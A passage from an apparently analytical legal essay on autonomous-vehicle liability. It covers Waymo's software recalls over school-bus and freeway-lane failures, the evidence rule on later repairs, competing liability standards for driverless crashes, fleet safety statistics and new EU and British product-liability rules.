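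| November 2026 | 4,488 | 11 entries into closed freeway lanes | Freeway driving stopped, software still in development | Up to 49 days |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | A collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic | Software | – |

A software fault can be in every recalled car, whereas a weak switch may be in only some. In Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards, at an angle that put it partly in the next lane, and Waymo's software predicted the pickup's path wrongly. One Waymo car hit the pickup, the tow truck drove on, and several minutes later another Waymo car hit it too, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). Waymo put the share of recalled cars with the defect at 100%, as it did in every filing up to June 2026. GM said that at most about one car in nine in its last ignition-switch recall had a bad part.

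The repairs were quick. After a car hit a pole in a Phoenix alley on 21 May 2024, Waymo had new software in all 672 cars by 3 June and new maps by 6 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024). Such updates are not always sent over the air, and The Drive reported that Waymo's engineers installed this one at the company's depot.

Waymo can also restrict where its cars go, which GM could not do with cars it had sold. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove in anyway. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo that same day restricted driving near roads at risk of flooding, and that it decided on a recall four days later. The report reached the agency on 1 May, five working days after the decision (NHTSA, 2026).

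Waymo took much longer to issue a recall over its cars' collisions with gates. NHTSA cited seven between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo told the agency of nine more. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo finished installing better software on 26 December 2024 but did not decide on a recall until 1 May 2025. The time from the first collision to that decision was longer than the 20 months of delay that GM admitted. However, nobody was hurt in any of the 16 collisions, and Waymo was discussing with NHTSA how to weigh the risk from its cars against the risk from human drivers.

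Waymo owns every recalled car, so it has no other owners to notify and faces no claims that a defect lowered a car's value, like the 11.9 million made against GM. If a fault injures nobody, only a regulator can make the company pay for it.

### The school-bus failures

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove past while the bus's stop arm was still out. Waymo's monitoring staff detected the event, but the company realised only later that it was significant.

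NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo had already programmed its cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles, and that feature had not caused this problem before. The release changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and move off to clear the road. Each feature was reasonable on its own, but together they caused a defect, much as GM's power cut-off and airbag module had.

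In October, Waymo's engineers noticed that the company's cars were passing more buses, and traced the cause. On 30 October its Field Safety Committee approved a hotfix, an urgent software change outside the normal release schedule, and Waymo installed it between 5 and 17 November. The company's Safety Board decided to issue a recall on 2 December. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

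NHTSA had opened an investigation on 17 October in response to a news report about a Waymo car in Atlanta, not to anything Waymo had filed, according to Michigan Public (2025). NHTSA's reporting order covers crashes, so a company can log many near misses that it has no duty to report. Other evidence came from cameras on all 519 of the Austin school district's buses. By 20 November the district had counted 19 illegal passes. In one of them, The Robot Report noted, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

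Five of the 19 violations came after Waymo told the district on 5 November that the update was in place. The update did not reach every car until 17 November, which weakens those five as evidence that the repair failed. Later violations are stronger evidence. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reported that the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for four hours of tests in early December, and recorded two or three more violations afterwards. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* put the count at 20 that month, and by mid-January it was 24.

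In at least one case, the immediate cause was a person's mistake rather than the software. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on 12 January 2026. It sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. If a child had been injured, a lawyer could have blamed the agent, or a design that let one mistaken answer send the car past the bus.

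Five human drivers passed the same bus. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo's Safety Board considered how often people do this before deciding on the recall, and that the company believed its November update had made its cars better than human drivers in this situation. The Austin figures allow a rough comparison with human drivers, but they include incidents from before and after the update, so they do not test that claim. The district records a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. Waymo's 24 came in about half a school year, a rate of 48 a year, or 0.7% of the total. To match the average driver, Waymo's cars would have had to make up about 0.7% of the traffic that met a stopped bus. That share seems high for a service less than a year old in the city, although each robotaxi covers far more miles than a private car.

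In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars. A recall query examines whether an earlier remedy worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). If that is right, later changes may have worked where the hotfix fell short. The public cannot check this because NHTSA treats the total number of incidents as confidential in its summary.

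Nobody seems to have been hurt in the school-bus incidents, so they have produced no injury claim to test in court. The Austin district said it was considering legal action. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, though no school bus was involved. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported that NHTSA began investigating within days, as did the NTSB. Waymo said that the child had run out from behind a parked vehicle and that its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. People have sued Waymo over other injuries. Jenifer Hanki, a San Francisco cyclist, sued in 2025 after a passenger opened a Waymo car's door into her path. She blamed the system that is supposed to warn passengers about approaching cyclists.

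### Repairs that did not last

Waymo validated its school-bus hotfix before installing it but still had further incidents, because no test covers every arrangement of buses, lanes and other drivers.

In April 2026 six Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had added safeguards. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction, partly because the software gave more weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on 8 June to issue a recall. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June with new software.

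Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports from the recall filing that the company updated the software on 6 November, and that three days later three cars drove into lanes marked as closed by cones. Eight entries in 37 days is about one every five days, so there would probably have been no entries for three days even if the update did nothing. Three entries in one day are therefore a bad sign, although if all three cars met the same cones, they are little more evidence than a single failure.

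California's DMV then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety", and the company stopped freeway trips nationwide. It filed the recall on 19 November without a finished repair. The closed-lane events had caused no collisions or injuries, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026), but a fleet can be much safer than human drivers overall and still have a particular defect that its owner must report.

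### When a fleet's fault counts as known

A fault in every car should show itself sooner than a fault in a few. If it causes an event at a rate of $p$ per mile and the fleet drives $m$ miles a day, the average wait for the first event is

$$\text{days} = \frac{1}{p \times m}$$

If 4,000 robotaxis each drove 100 miles a day, they would cover 400,000 miles a day in total. A fault as rare as the one Cruise described, once in 10 million to 100 million miles, would appear after about 25 to 250 days. Near misses happen more often than injuries, so a company that looks for them should find the fault sooner.

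The Cobalts covered far more miles than any robotaxi fleet, but GM still took years to understand the fault in their ignition switch. The main difference is that Waymo receives a recording of each event, which its staff review. They found the cause of the school-bus fault in weeks, whereas GM's investigators took about five years after they began tracking the airbag failures.

Under *Feldman*, a manufacturer is expected to know what an attentive expert would know, and at a robotaxi company that expert would presumably read the logs. A plaintiff could therefore argue that Waymo should have known of the school-bus fault from 22 September, when its staff flagged the first event. Waymo's best reply is that one odd event in millions of miles means little until similar ones occur, and that it is easy to pick out in hindsight. That reply no longer works by October, because Waymo's engineers had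 found the cause by then.

Waymo would then have to explain why it kept driving near schools. On 20 November the Austin school district demanded that it stop during the hours when children travel, and Waymo refused. If one of its cars had hit a child at a school bus that winter, the demand and the refusal would have been strong evidence for punitive damages, much as the NTSB's 2017 recommendations were against Tesla. How far a jury should consider the company's knowledge depends on whether it treats the car as a product or as a driver.

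Waymo acted quickly, but the recall deadline still has its old weakness, because it runs from a decision made inside the company. Waymo's Field Safety Committee approved the school-bus hotfix on 30 October, and its Safety Board decided on a recall 33 days later. The 1983 GM ruling applied the duty even to a company that had not decided but should have. Under that ruling, NHTSA could argue that approving an emergency repair for cars that pass school buses amounts to deciding that the fault is a safety defect. Waymo could answer that it repairs many things that are not defects, and that it needed time to work out how dangerous this one was. The delay harmed nobody because the repair came first. If the deadline ran from the repair, companies would be tempted to delay repairs.

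### Version records and silent changes

GM's engineer kept the old part number when he strengthened the switch. A robotaxi company could hardly hide a change from its own staff that way, because it has to know which software each car is running. Waymo's recall filings identify the affected cars by software release, and the school-bus filing identifies the August release that introduced the fault. An injured person's lawyer could ask for the software version in the car on the day of the crash and every later version.

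A version number shows that the software changed, but not what changed or why. The November release that fixed the school-bus fault also contained other improvements to the cars' behaviour around buses, so an outsider could not tell from its date which change was the repair. Only the company's records of each change would show that, and an engineer could record a safety repair as a general improvement.

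A company could also repair a software defect without dealers or owners ever finding out. NHTSA addressed this in an October 2021 letter to Tesla, which had sent out an update to help Autopilot detect emergency vehicles but had not filed a recall. The agency wrote that a manufacturer must file one whenever an over-the-air update mitigates a defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk. Elon Musk later said the word "recall" was "anachronistic" for such updates. The word does fit poorly, since nobody brings the car back, but the filing gives the public a dated account of the fault. Without the school-bus filing, outsiders would know about the Austin videos but little about the cause.

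The duty still depends on the company judging that a fault is a safety defect. NHTSA learned about the school buses from the news and asked about the gates after reading crash reports. A fault that caused only near misses, in places without cameras, could go unreported.

### A later patch as evidence of a defect

If a robotaxi injures someone and the company patches the software the following week, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally bars using the patch to prove that the old version was defective. The rule applies to any step that would have made an earlier injury less likely, and it also bars using such a step to prove negligence or the need for a warning. The usual justification is that companies would be slower to make repairs if each one counted against them in court.

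The rule protects only steps taken after the injury, as a 1997 amendment made explicit. Fleet operators patch their cars often, so the same patch can be protected in one lawsuit and not in another. If a Waymo car had injured a child at a school bus on 1 October 2025, the rule would have kept out evidence of the November hotfix. If the injury had happened in January 2026, after the hotfix, the child's lawyer could have used the hotfix to show that Waymo knew of the danger. The worst case for Waymo would be an injury on 10 November by a car still waiting for the update, because the company would already have had a repair ready.

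The jury can still hear about a protected patch if the plaintiff offers it for another purpose. For example, if the company disputes that safer software was feasible, the plaintiff can point to the software the company installed a week later. Companies usually avoid this by conceding that the change was possible. In a design-defect case, that concession helps the plaintiff, who otherwise has to prove that a reasonable alternative existed. She would still have to show that leaving out that alternative was unreasonable.

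Several federal appeals courts also distinguish a repair from the investigation that led to it. In those courts, a safety committee's analysis of a crash may be admissible even if the patch is not, unless lawyers directed the work and can claim privilege. The analysis is often more damaging than the patch, because it can show what the engineers thought was wrong and how long they had suspected it.

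Recalls are harder to classify under Rule 407. Some courts reason that the rule exists to encourage voluntary repairs and so does not cover repairs that a regulator compels. Waymo calls its recalls voluntary, but federal law requires a company to report a safety defect once it has decided that one exists, and NHTSA was already investigating when Waymo recalled its software over the gates and the school buses. A judge could reasonably treat these recalls as either voluntary or compelled.

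State courts have their own rules on evidence of later repairs, and California's is the least helpful to a robotaxi company. In *Ault v. International Harvester Co.* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that the state's version of the rule does not apply to strict liability claims. The court reasoned that a mass producer would not risk many more lawsuits by leaving a defect in place just to keep one repair out of evidence. This argument is even stronger for a robotaxi company, because its whole fleet may repeat the error the next day and its permit may depend on stopping it. But a federal court in California would normally apply Rule 407 to the same crash, so whether jurors hear about the patch may depend on which court hears the case.

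## How a driverless crash could be judged: defective product or careless driver

A person injured by a robotaxi can argue that the car was a defective product or that it was a careless driver. A design-defect claim usually depends on what the maker could have foreseen and what a safer design would have cost, while a claim of careless driving depends on what a competent driver would have done in the car's place. Scholars have proposed rules based on each approach, and some of these rules would make the company pay without proof of either a defect or carelessness.

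### Nilsson v. General Motors

An early lawsuit treated the car as a careless driver. On 7 December 2017, a self-driving Chevrolet Bolt from Cruise, GM's subsidiary, was driving along Oak Street in San Francisco with a human backup driver. It began to move left from the centre lane, abandoned the move when the gap shrank, and slid back into a motorcycle passing on the right, according to Popular Science's *A motorcyclist is suing GM after crashing into its self-driving car*. The rider, Oscar Nilsson, sued GM the next month. Courthouse News' *Self-Driving Injury* called the case possibly the first lawsuit of its kind.

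Nilsson alleged that GM had a duty to make its car obey traffic laws, and that GM breached it because the car "drove in such a negligent manner" that it veered into the next lane. His lawyer quoted these words in a press release, *Lemberg Law Sues General Motors for Injuries from a Self-Driving Car* (2018). Nilsson's claim thus assigned the duty to GM but attributed the careless driving to the car.

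Nilsson said that the Bolt had already left the lane when he rode forward. According to Marchant and Bazzi's *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (2020), however, he was riding between two lanes and the police report blamed only him. The two sides settled by the end of May 2018 on undisclosed terms, so no judge decided whether a car can drive negligently, whether a jury should compare it with a human driver, or whether the backup driver's failed attempt to steer away made any difference. Marchant and Bazzi doubt that a lawyer would have taken the case if a person had been driving the Bolt. GM may have paid to avoid publicity or a jury, so the settlement is poor evidence that Nilsson's theory would have worked.

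### An invented crash

Suppose a company's robotaxis drive 100 million miles a year on city streets. One evening, one of them meets a cyclist towing a cargo trailer at a junction. The software classifies the bicycle and trailer as a parked object and predicts that it will stay still, so the car pulls out in front of the cyclist. Her injuries cost $2 million. An attentive human driver would have seen her moving and waited.

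All the figures are invented, though the first two are close to Waymo's:

- Human drivers covering the same miles would injure 24 cyclists a year.
- The company's cars injure four.
- The cars meet a cyclist with this kind of trailer 10,000 times a year and misclassify 1% of them. Of those 100 errors, 98 harm nobody and two cause an injury, at an average cost of $2 million.
- Retraining the software on more footage of trailers, and testing the result, would cost $1 million and prevent three-quarters of these injuries.

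In the first version of the story, the company knew of the fault because its staff had flagged a series of near misses in the logs three months earlier. In the second, nobody had noticed the fault, but reasonable testing would have exposed it. If the company had staged 300 encounters with such trailers, the chance of seeing no error would have been $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. In the third, nobody could have found the fault. The trailer's cover was a new material that had gone on sale a week before the crash, and it distorted the sensors' readings in a way no engineer had recorded.

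### Ordinary product liability

Villasenor's *Products Liability and Driverless Cars* (2014) argued that existing law could handle driverless-car crashes without broad new liability statutes, because courts had adapted product liability to new technology for half a century and the threat of lawsuits already gave companies a strong reason to make their cars safe. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) makes the same case for new technology in general, arguing that legislators have to guess how a new device will develop and that established companies tend to shape the rules in their own favour.

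Under the risk-utility test, the cyclist would compare the cost of the retraining with the harm it would prevent in a year:

$$\$1 \text{ million} < 2 \times 0.75 \times \$2 \text{ million} = \$3 \text{ million}$$

The design is defective if the company knew of the fault or should have found it. If nobody could have found it, the company would escape liability in most states. The company could also win the second version by showing that the fix would cause harm of its own. If the retrained software braked for harmless objects and caused $2.5 million a year in rear-end collisions, the net benefit would be only $500,000, and leaving the software alone would be reasonable.

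The cyclist's main difficulty is proof. Robert Peck, writing in the Hastings Law Journal, thinks it makes no sense to expect an injured person to examine and improve millions of lines of code. He predicts that courts will stop requiring a reasonable alternative design and return to consumer expectations. A defender of the current rule could answer that the cyclist's expert could propose an alternative without writing new code, such as having the car wait whenever the software is unsure what an object is, much as Michael Barr proposed a simple restart in the Toyota case. She would still need the expert and the company's records.

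Marchant and Bazzi have the opposite worry, that companies will pay too often. A driverless car can detect things that a person cannot, so after almost any crash a lawyer can argue that the car should have avoided the collision, even if somebody else caused it. They expect fewer crashes, but they also expect manufacturers' share of liability to rise, and perhaps their total liability too. They think jurors will be harsh on unfamiliar technology and award punitive damages more often.

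Their leading example is the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car hit in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across an unlit road. Marchant and Bazzi think a human driver would probably have killed her too. But the car's lidar, a laser sensor that works in the dark, had reportedly detected her six seconds before the crash, early enough to stop. Uber had disabled the automatic braking, and the car's human operator was watching a television show on her phone. Holding Uber to what its own equipment could do seems reasonable, because it already had the safer design and had switched it off. The worry is stronger when the car would have needed a capability that nobody had yet built to avoid the crash.

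### Why a neural network blurs two kinds of defect

In Villasenor's example of a manufacturing defect in software, a company accidentally ships one car with a flawed prototype of its braking program, while the other cars get the tested version. The car with the prototype clearly differs from the intended design.

The cyclist's case is harder if a neural network classified her trailer. Engineers choose the network's structure, its training examples and the measure of success that training is meant to improve. Training then sets the weights, the millions of numbers that determine how the network responds to an image. No engineer chooses those numbers, so it is unclear what the "intended design" is.

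If the design is the network's finished weights, every car matches it and there is no manufacturing defect. Judge Bloom used similar reasoning when she dismissed the manufacturing-defect claim in *Benavides*. But if the design is what the company wanted the network to do, such as recognise cyclists, then weights that fail to do it depart from the design. The jurors in Dionne Spain's case against GM took a similar view of an ignition switch that was below specification. On this reading, the company would be liable even if nobody could have found the fault.

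Training also resembles production in a factory. Two runs with the same data but different random starting values produce different weights, and one may handle trailers worse than the other. If a contractor mislabelled thousands of trailers as parked objects, the error would be much like a bad batch of steel.

The company's best reply is that every network makes some errors, and that treating each one as a manufacturing defect would make the company strictly liable for all of them. It could also write its requirement as a rate. If the target was to classify 98% of trailers correctly, software that gets 99% right meets it, and the cyclist would have to bring a design claim, arguing that the target itself was unreasonable. The outcome would then depend partly on how the company worded its own documents, which gives it a reason to be vague.

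### Judging the whole fleet

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, would judge the software by the record of the whole fleet. He reasons that because one operating system drives every car, data on all of them are better evidence of its quality than the details of one crash. According to NYU Law's *Rules of the Road* (2017), he argues that a company meets its duty of reasonable design if testing before release shows that the fleet is at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles. Geistfeld would also require the company to warn buyers of the remaining risk, which it could do by telling them the car's annual insurance premium.

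The company would still be strictly liable for broken hardware and programming errors. It could also be liable if it had designed the system to protect its customers at the expense of bystanders. The cyclist could not easily make that claim, because cyclists are six times safer around these cars than around human drivers. If the tests before release had shown anything close to that figure, her design claim would fail in the second and third versions. Those tests are a weaker defence in the first version, where the company learned of the danger after release and kept running the cars. She could also argue that misclassifying the trailer was a programming error, and it is hard to tell an error from normal performance in a network that is right 99% of the time.

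The strongest objection is that Geistfeld's benchmark is wrong for a design claim. Under the Third Restatement, the car is compared with the same car plus the $1 million fix, not with a human driver. With the fix, the fleet would injure 2.5 cyclists a year instead of four. Geistfeld's defenders can reply that a jury sees one victim and one missing fix but not the people the design saved, and that companies may hold back safer cars if they cannot predict such verdicts. This is a good argument for letting the jury hear the fleet's record, but it doesn't explain why a company should be free to skip a repair that prevents three times its cost in injuries.

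It is also hard to prove safety before release. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, put the American death rate at about one per 74 million miles. Half that rate is one per 148 million. If a fleet's true rate is $r$ deaths per mile, its chance of driving $n$ miles without a death is $e^{-rn}$, so to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per 148 million, it would need

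$$n \approx \frac{3}{r} = 3 \times 148 \text{ million} = 444 \text{ million miles}$$

without a single death. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by June 2026, years after it opened to the public. A company can establish injury rates much sooner. At the human rate in the invented example, 25 million miles without injuring a cyclist would be enough to show a twofold improvement. But each major software release raises the question of whether the earlier miles still count.

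### The evidence that driverless cars are safer

Almost all the evidence concerns Waymo, because other companies do not publish their driverless mileage.

| Source | Driverless miles | What it counts | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss Re, with Waymo | 25.3 million | Liability insurance claims | 88% fewer for property damage, 92% fewer for injury |
| IIHS | About 50 million, 2021–2024 | Crashes a person would normally report to police | 68% fewer |
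| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Crashes in which anyone was hurt | 82% fewer |

Human Progress' *Waymo is safer than even the most advanced human driven vehicles* quotes nine property damage claims against Waymo, compared with 78 expected for human drivers, and two injury claims, compared with 26 expected. Both injury claims were still open. The insurer Swiss Re based the human benchmark on more than 500,000 claims.

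The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, studied the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that the researchers removed duplicates and kept the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported. This left 64 driverless Waymo crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

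Waymo's *Safety Impact* uses police records from the places where the company operates, weighted towards the areas where its cars drive most, and excludes freeways. It adjusts the human injury rate upwards because NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. On that basis, Waymo's cars injured cyclists in nine crashes, compared with an estimated 65 for human drivers. Nine is few enough for chance to matter, but even if the underlying figure were 17, the top of the usual 95% range, the reduction would still be about 74%.

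The company's own figure for all injury crashes, 82% fewer, is very close to IIHS's 81%. The two are not fully independent, since both rely on Waymo's mileage and on crash reports that the companies write themselves. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) gives a reason for caution about such reports. Jang had a language model decide from the companies' written accounts which vehicle had struck the other. The coded data on points of contact showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of these from the written accounts.

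Critics can also question the human benchmark, which includes drunk drivers and old cars. Koopman and Widen describe one version of this problem as a "risk subsidy," in which a car is safer than average only because it has modern emergency braking, while its automated driving makes it less safe. Swiss Re partly addressed this by comparing Waymo's cars with human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, and found 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

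Empty robotaxis also complicate the comparison, because a car with nobody inside has fewer people to hurt. Jang found that among fairly serious crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured somebody, compared with 66% for human drivers. With a passenger on board, the driverless figure rose to 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an inflated airbag also fell by 82%. Empty cars don't affect the figures for cyclists, who are always outside the car.

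There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than the drivers around them, but little evidence about other companies' cars. Waymo does not report a separate result for deaths because its cars have not yet driven far enough.

### Why a better average does not answer one claim

A bus driver with twenty years of safe driving is still liable for running a red light. Her record shows that she is usually careful, but not that she was careful that day. Likewise, even if a fleet injures four cyclists instead of 24, injuring the one with the trailer may still have been unreasonable.

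A bad release can also be hard to see in Waymo's average, which pools every version of its software. If one release had doubled the rate of injury crashes for 20 million miles before the company replaced it, Waymo's cars would have had about 13 injury crashes in addition to the roughly 182 they had, and the reported reduction would have fallen from 82% to 81%.

Koopman and Widen add that the total leaves out who gets hurt and how. They imagine automated cars that halve road deaths, but whose victims are all children getting on or off school buses. They also imagine cars that cut pedestrian deaths by 90%, but cause every remaining death by rolling through a stop sign. Few people would call either fleet safe enough, and most would expect the company to fix the pattern.

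Suppose self-driving cars hit white cars more often than human drivers do but have fewer collisions overall. Abbott (2018), in *The Reasonable Computer*, would not hold that pattern against them when choosing the standard of liability. That makes sense if the only choice is between these cars and human drivers, but in most lawsuits the company could also have repaired the fault and kept the cars on the road.

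The record can still be used legitimately in court to show that a proposed fix would cause more crashes than it prevents. A company that can point to it will also look less like one that disregarded human life, which matters for punitive damages.

### Treating the car as a driver

Abbott proposes judging the car's driving by a negligence standard. The manufacturer would first have to prove that its computer is safer on average than a person. If it did, the jury would judge the computer's actions as it would a human driver's, without examining the design. If the manufacturer could not prove this, strict liability would apply. Either way, the company that supplied the computer would pay any damages.

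He wants this change because he thinks strict liability discourages companies from replacing people with safer machines. In his example, a person who causes one death per 100 million miles and a computer that causes one per billion each drive 10 billion miles, and 110 people die. Making the computer ten times safer would cut the total to 101, but replacing the person with a second computer would cut it to 20. He therefore accepts a weaker incentive to improve each machine in return for a stronger incentive to use more of them.

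The arithmetic is correct, but Abbott overstates how strict current law is. As Villasenor points out, the Third Restatement's test for design defects is already close to negligence. Abbott's rule would be worse for the company in the third version of the cyclist's case. The company's engineers could not have found the fault, but an attentive driver would have seen the bicycle moving, so under Abbott's rule the car drove negligently.

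Philip Koopman, who testified against Toyota in the *Bookout* trial, and the law professor William Widen propose a similar test without the entry requirement. Legislatures would create a "computer driver", a legal fiction that is negligent whenever it drives less carefully than an attentive and unimpaired person would have in similar circumstances. Koopman's *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (2023) would keep product liability for its more usual role, but not as the only remedy for everyday crashes. Widen and Koopman's *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023) also gives a constitutional reason for the proposal. The federal government regulates equipment and the states regulate drivers, so if the law treated the computer driver as equipment, power over liability could shift to the federal government.

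A driverless car could be judged careless even though it has no mind. Jurors already judge human drivers by what a reasonable person would have done, and they rarely need to know what the driver was thinking. A cyclist hit by a driverless car would prove her case with a video of the junction and would not need an expert on neural networks.

The more serious objection is that comparing the car with a human driver can be too lenient. Suppose the cyclist had been riding without lights and had come out from behind a truck, so that any human driver would have hit her, but the car's lidar had detected her in time for the car to stop. If the car hit her anyway, it would pass the human-driver test even though its company could have prevented the crash. Koopman and Widen would still allow her a product liability claim. Abbott would eventually judge computers against other computers, and human drivers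 against computers too.

Waymo's published average does not show whether its cars meet this standard, because it compares them with all local drivers, including impaired and distracted ones. Waymo has modelled an unimpaired driver who is watching the road, but says it cannot turn that model into a comparable crash rate because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

### Paying without proof of fault

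Law professors Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin propose a stricter rule, known as enterprise liability, that would make manufacturers responsible for all injuries arising from the operation of highly automated cars. Under this rule, the company would pay for the cyclist's injuries in every version. David Vladeck, also a law professor, proposes a narrower change. Abbott cites him for the view that different rules may be necessary when nobody can trace an injury to a design, manufacturing or programming defect, and Vladeck favours strict liability in those cases. His approach would change only the third version, since ordinary law already covers the first two.

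*Just Strict Liability*, a Cardozo Law Review article, argues on moral grounds that a company should compensate anyone its driverless vehicle hurts, even if its decision to use the machine was reasonable. On this view, people on the road owe each other attention, and a company chooses to withhold it by handing the driving to a machine that cannot perceive as a person does. This explains why a victim might deserve payment when nobody made a mistake, but the argument seems weaker if the machine notices cyclists more reliably than people do.

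Abbott's objection is strongest here, because a company that pays for every injury may charge more and so put fewer safe cars on the road. In the invented example, four injuries at $2 million each cost $8 million, or 8 cents a mile. Human drivers' 24 injuries would cost 48 cents a mile if every victim received full compensation. A much safer fleet could therefore bear strict liability more easily than Abbott suggests. But the comparison overstates the company's advantage, since many human drivers have too little insurance to pay $2 million, and Marchant and Bazzi expect juries to award more against a technology company. Enterprise liability would also need a rule for crashes that the cyclist caused herself.

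### Where the outcome changes

The table assumes that the company's tests before release met Geistfeld's standard and that Abbott would accept its cars as safer than human drivers. The last column covers the version of the crash in which the lidar detected her in time but a human driver would have hit her, and the company could have found the fault.

| Standard | Fault logged earlier | Findable by testing | Could not have been found | Findable, but a person would have hit her too |
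|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-utility | Pays | Pays | Usually does not pay | Pays |
| Consumer expectations, classic form | Pays | Pays | May pay | Uncertain |
| Geistfeld's fleet test | Uncertain | Does not pay | Does not pay | Does not pay |
| Comparison with a human driver | Pays | Pays | Pays | Does not pay, unless she also has a product claim |
| Enterprise liability | Pays | Pays | Pays | Pays |

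Whether the company had logged the fault or merely should have found it affects compensation only under Geistfeld's test. However, the cyclist could realistically seek punitive damages only if the company had logged the fault. A verdict that the car drove badly would not help her get them, because it would not establish what the company's staff knew.

Treating the car as a driver could therefore keep a company's knowledge of a defect hidden. Brooke Melton's lawyers uncovered GM's secret change to the ignition switch because they had to prove the switch was defective. A cyclist who could win with a video of the junction would have less reason to ask for the logs, and if the company paid promptly, nobody outside it might learn that its staff had known about the trailers for three months.

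## New laws on software defects in the European Union, Britain and the United States

If a software fault in a car injured a cyclist and nobody could have discovered the fault beforehand, she would usually get nothing from the manufacturer in an American court. In Finland the manufacturer would have to pay her, and under British rules the car's insurer would. In most of the European Union, the manufacturer would have to pay unless it proved that the fault was undiscoverable. Under a law that a senator proposed in Florida, she would usually lose even if ordinary testing would have found the fault. The table shows who would pay for her injuries.

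| Law | Nobody could have found the fault | Testing would have found it | The company knew and hid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most US states | Victim | Maker, if a reasonable alternative design existed | Maker, perhaps with punitive damages |
| EU directive | Victim, if the maker proves it | Maker | Maker |
| EU directive as applied in Finland | Maker | Maker | Maker |
| Britain, for a car driving itself | Insurer | Insurer, which can recover from the maker | Insurer, which can recover from the maker |
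| Florida's failed bill | Victim | Victim | Maker, on clear and convincing evidence |

### What the EU directive covers

A directive is an EU law that each member state must write into its own statutes, a step known as transposition. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces one from 1985, which already made manufacturers liable without proof of carelessness but did not mention software. The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Products sold earlier stay under the old rules, and so will most cars on European roads for years. (In the first version the new rules began after 9 December and the old ones covered products sold before it, so a product sold on the day itself fell under neither. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) moved the date back by a day.)

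The directive now treats software as a product, whether it runs in the car or in the cloud, and an AI developer as a manufacturer. A carmaker is liable for defects in any component it builds in, including free software written by volunteers, who are not liable. A company that makes a product for its own use is also a manufacturer, so a robotaxi firm could not escape liability by arguing that it never sold the car. Digital services that the car depends on, such as live traffic data, count as components too. That might extend to the remote staff who respond to a robotaxi's queries, but services as such fall outside the directive and a court would have to decide.

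A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public has a right to expect or that the law requires. This is close to the American consumer expectations test, and the injured person does not have to propose a better design. The European Union explains in the directive's recitals, or preamble, that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. Tesla's defence in Florida relied heavily on its manual and the driver's inattention, and both arguments would be weaker in Europe.

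Under the directive, the maker also cannot reduce what it owes because someone else was partly at fault, although the victim's own carelessness can still reduce it. In Florida Tesla owed only a third of the compensation. Under the directive it would have owed all of it and could then have sought a share from the driver.

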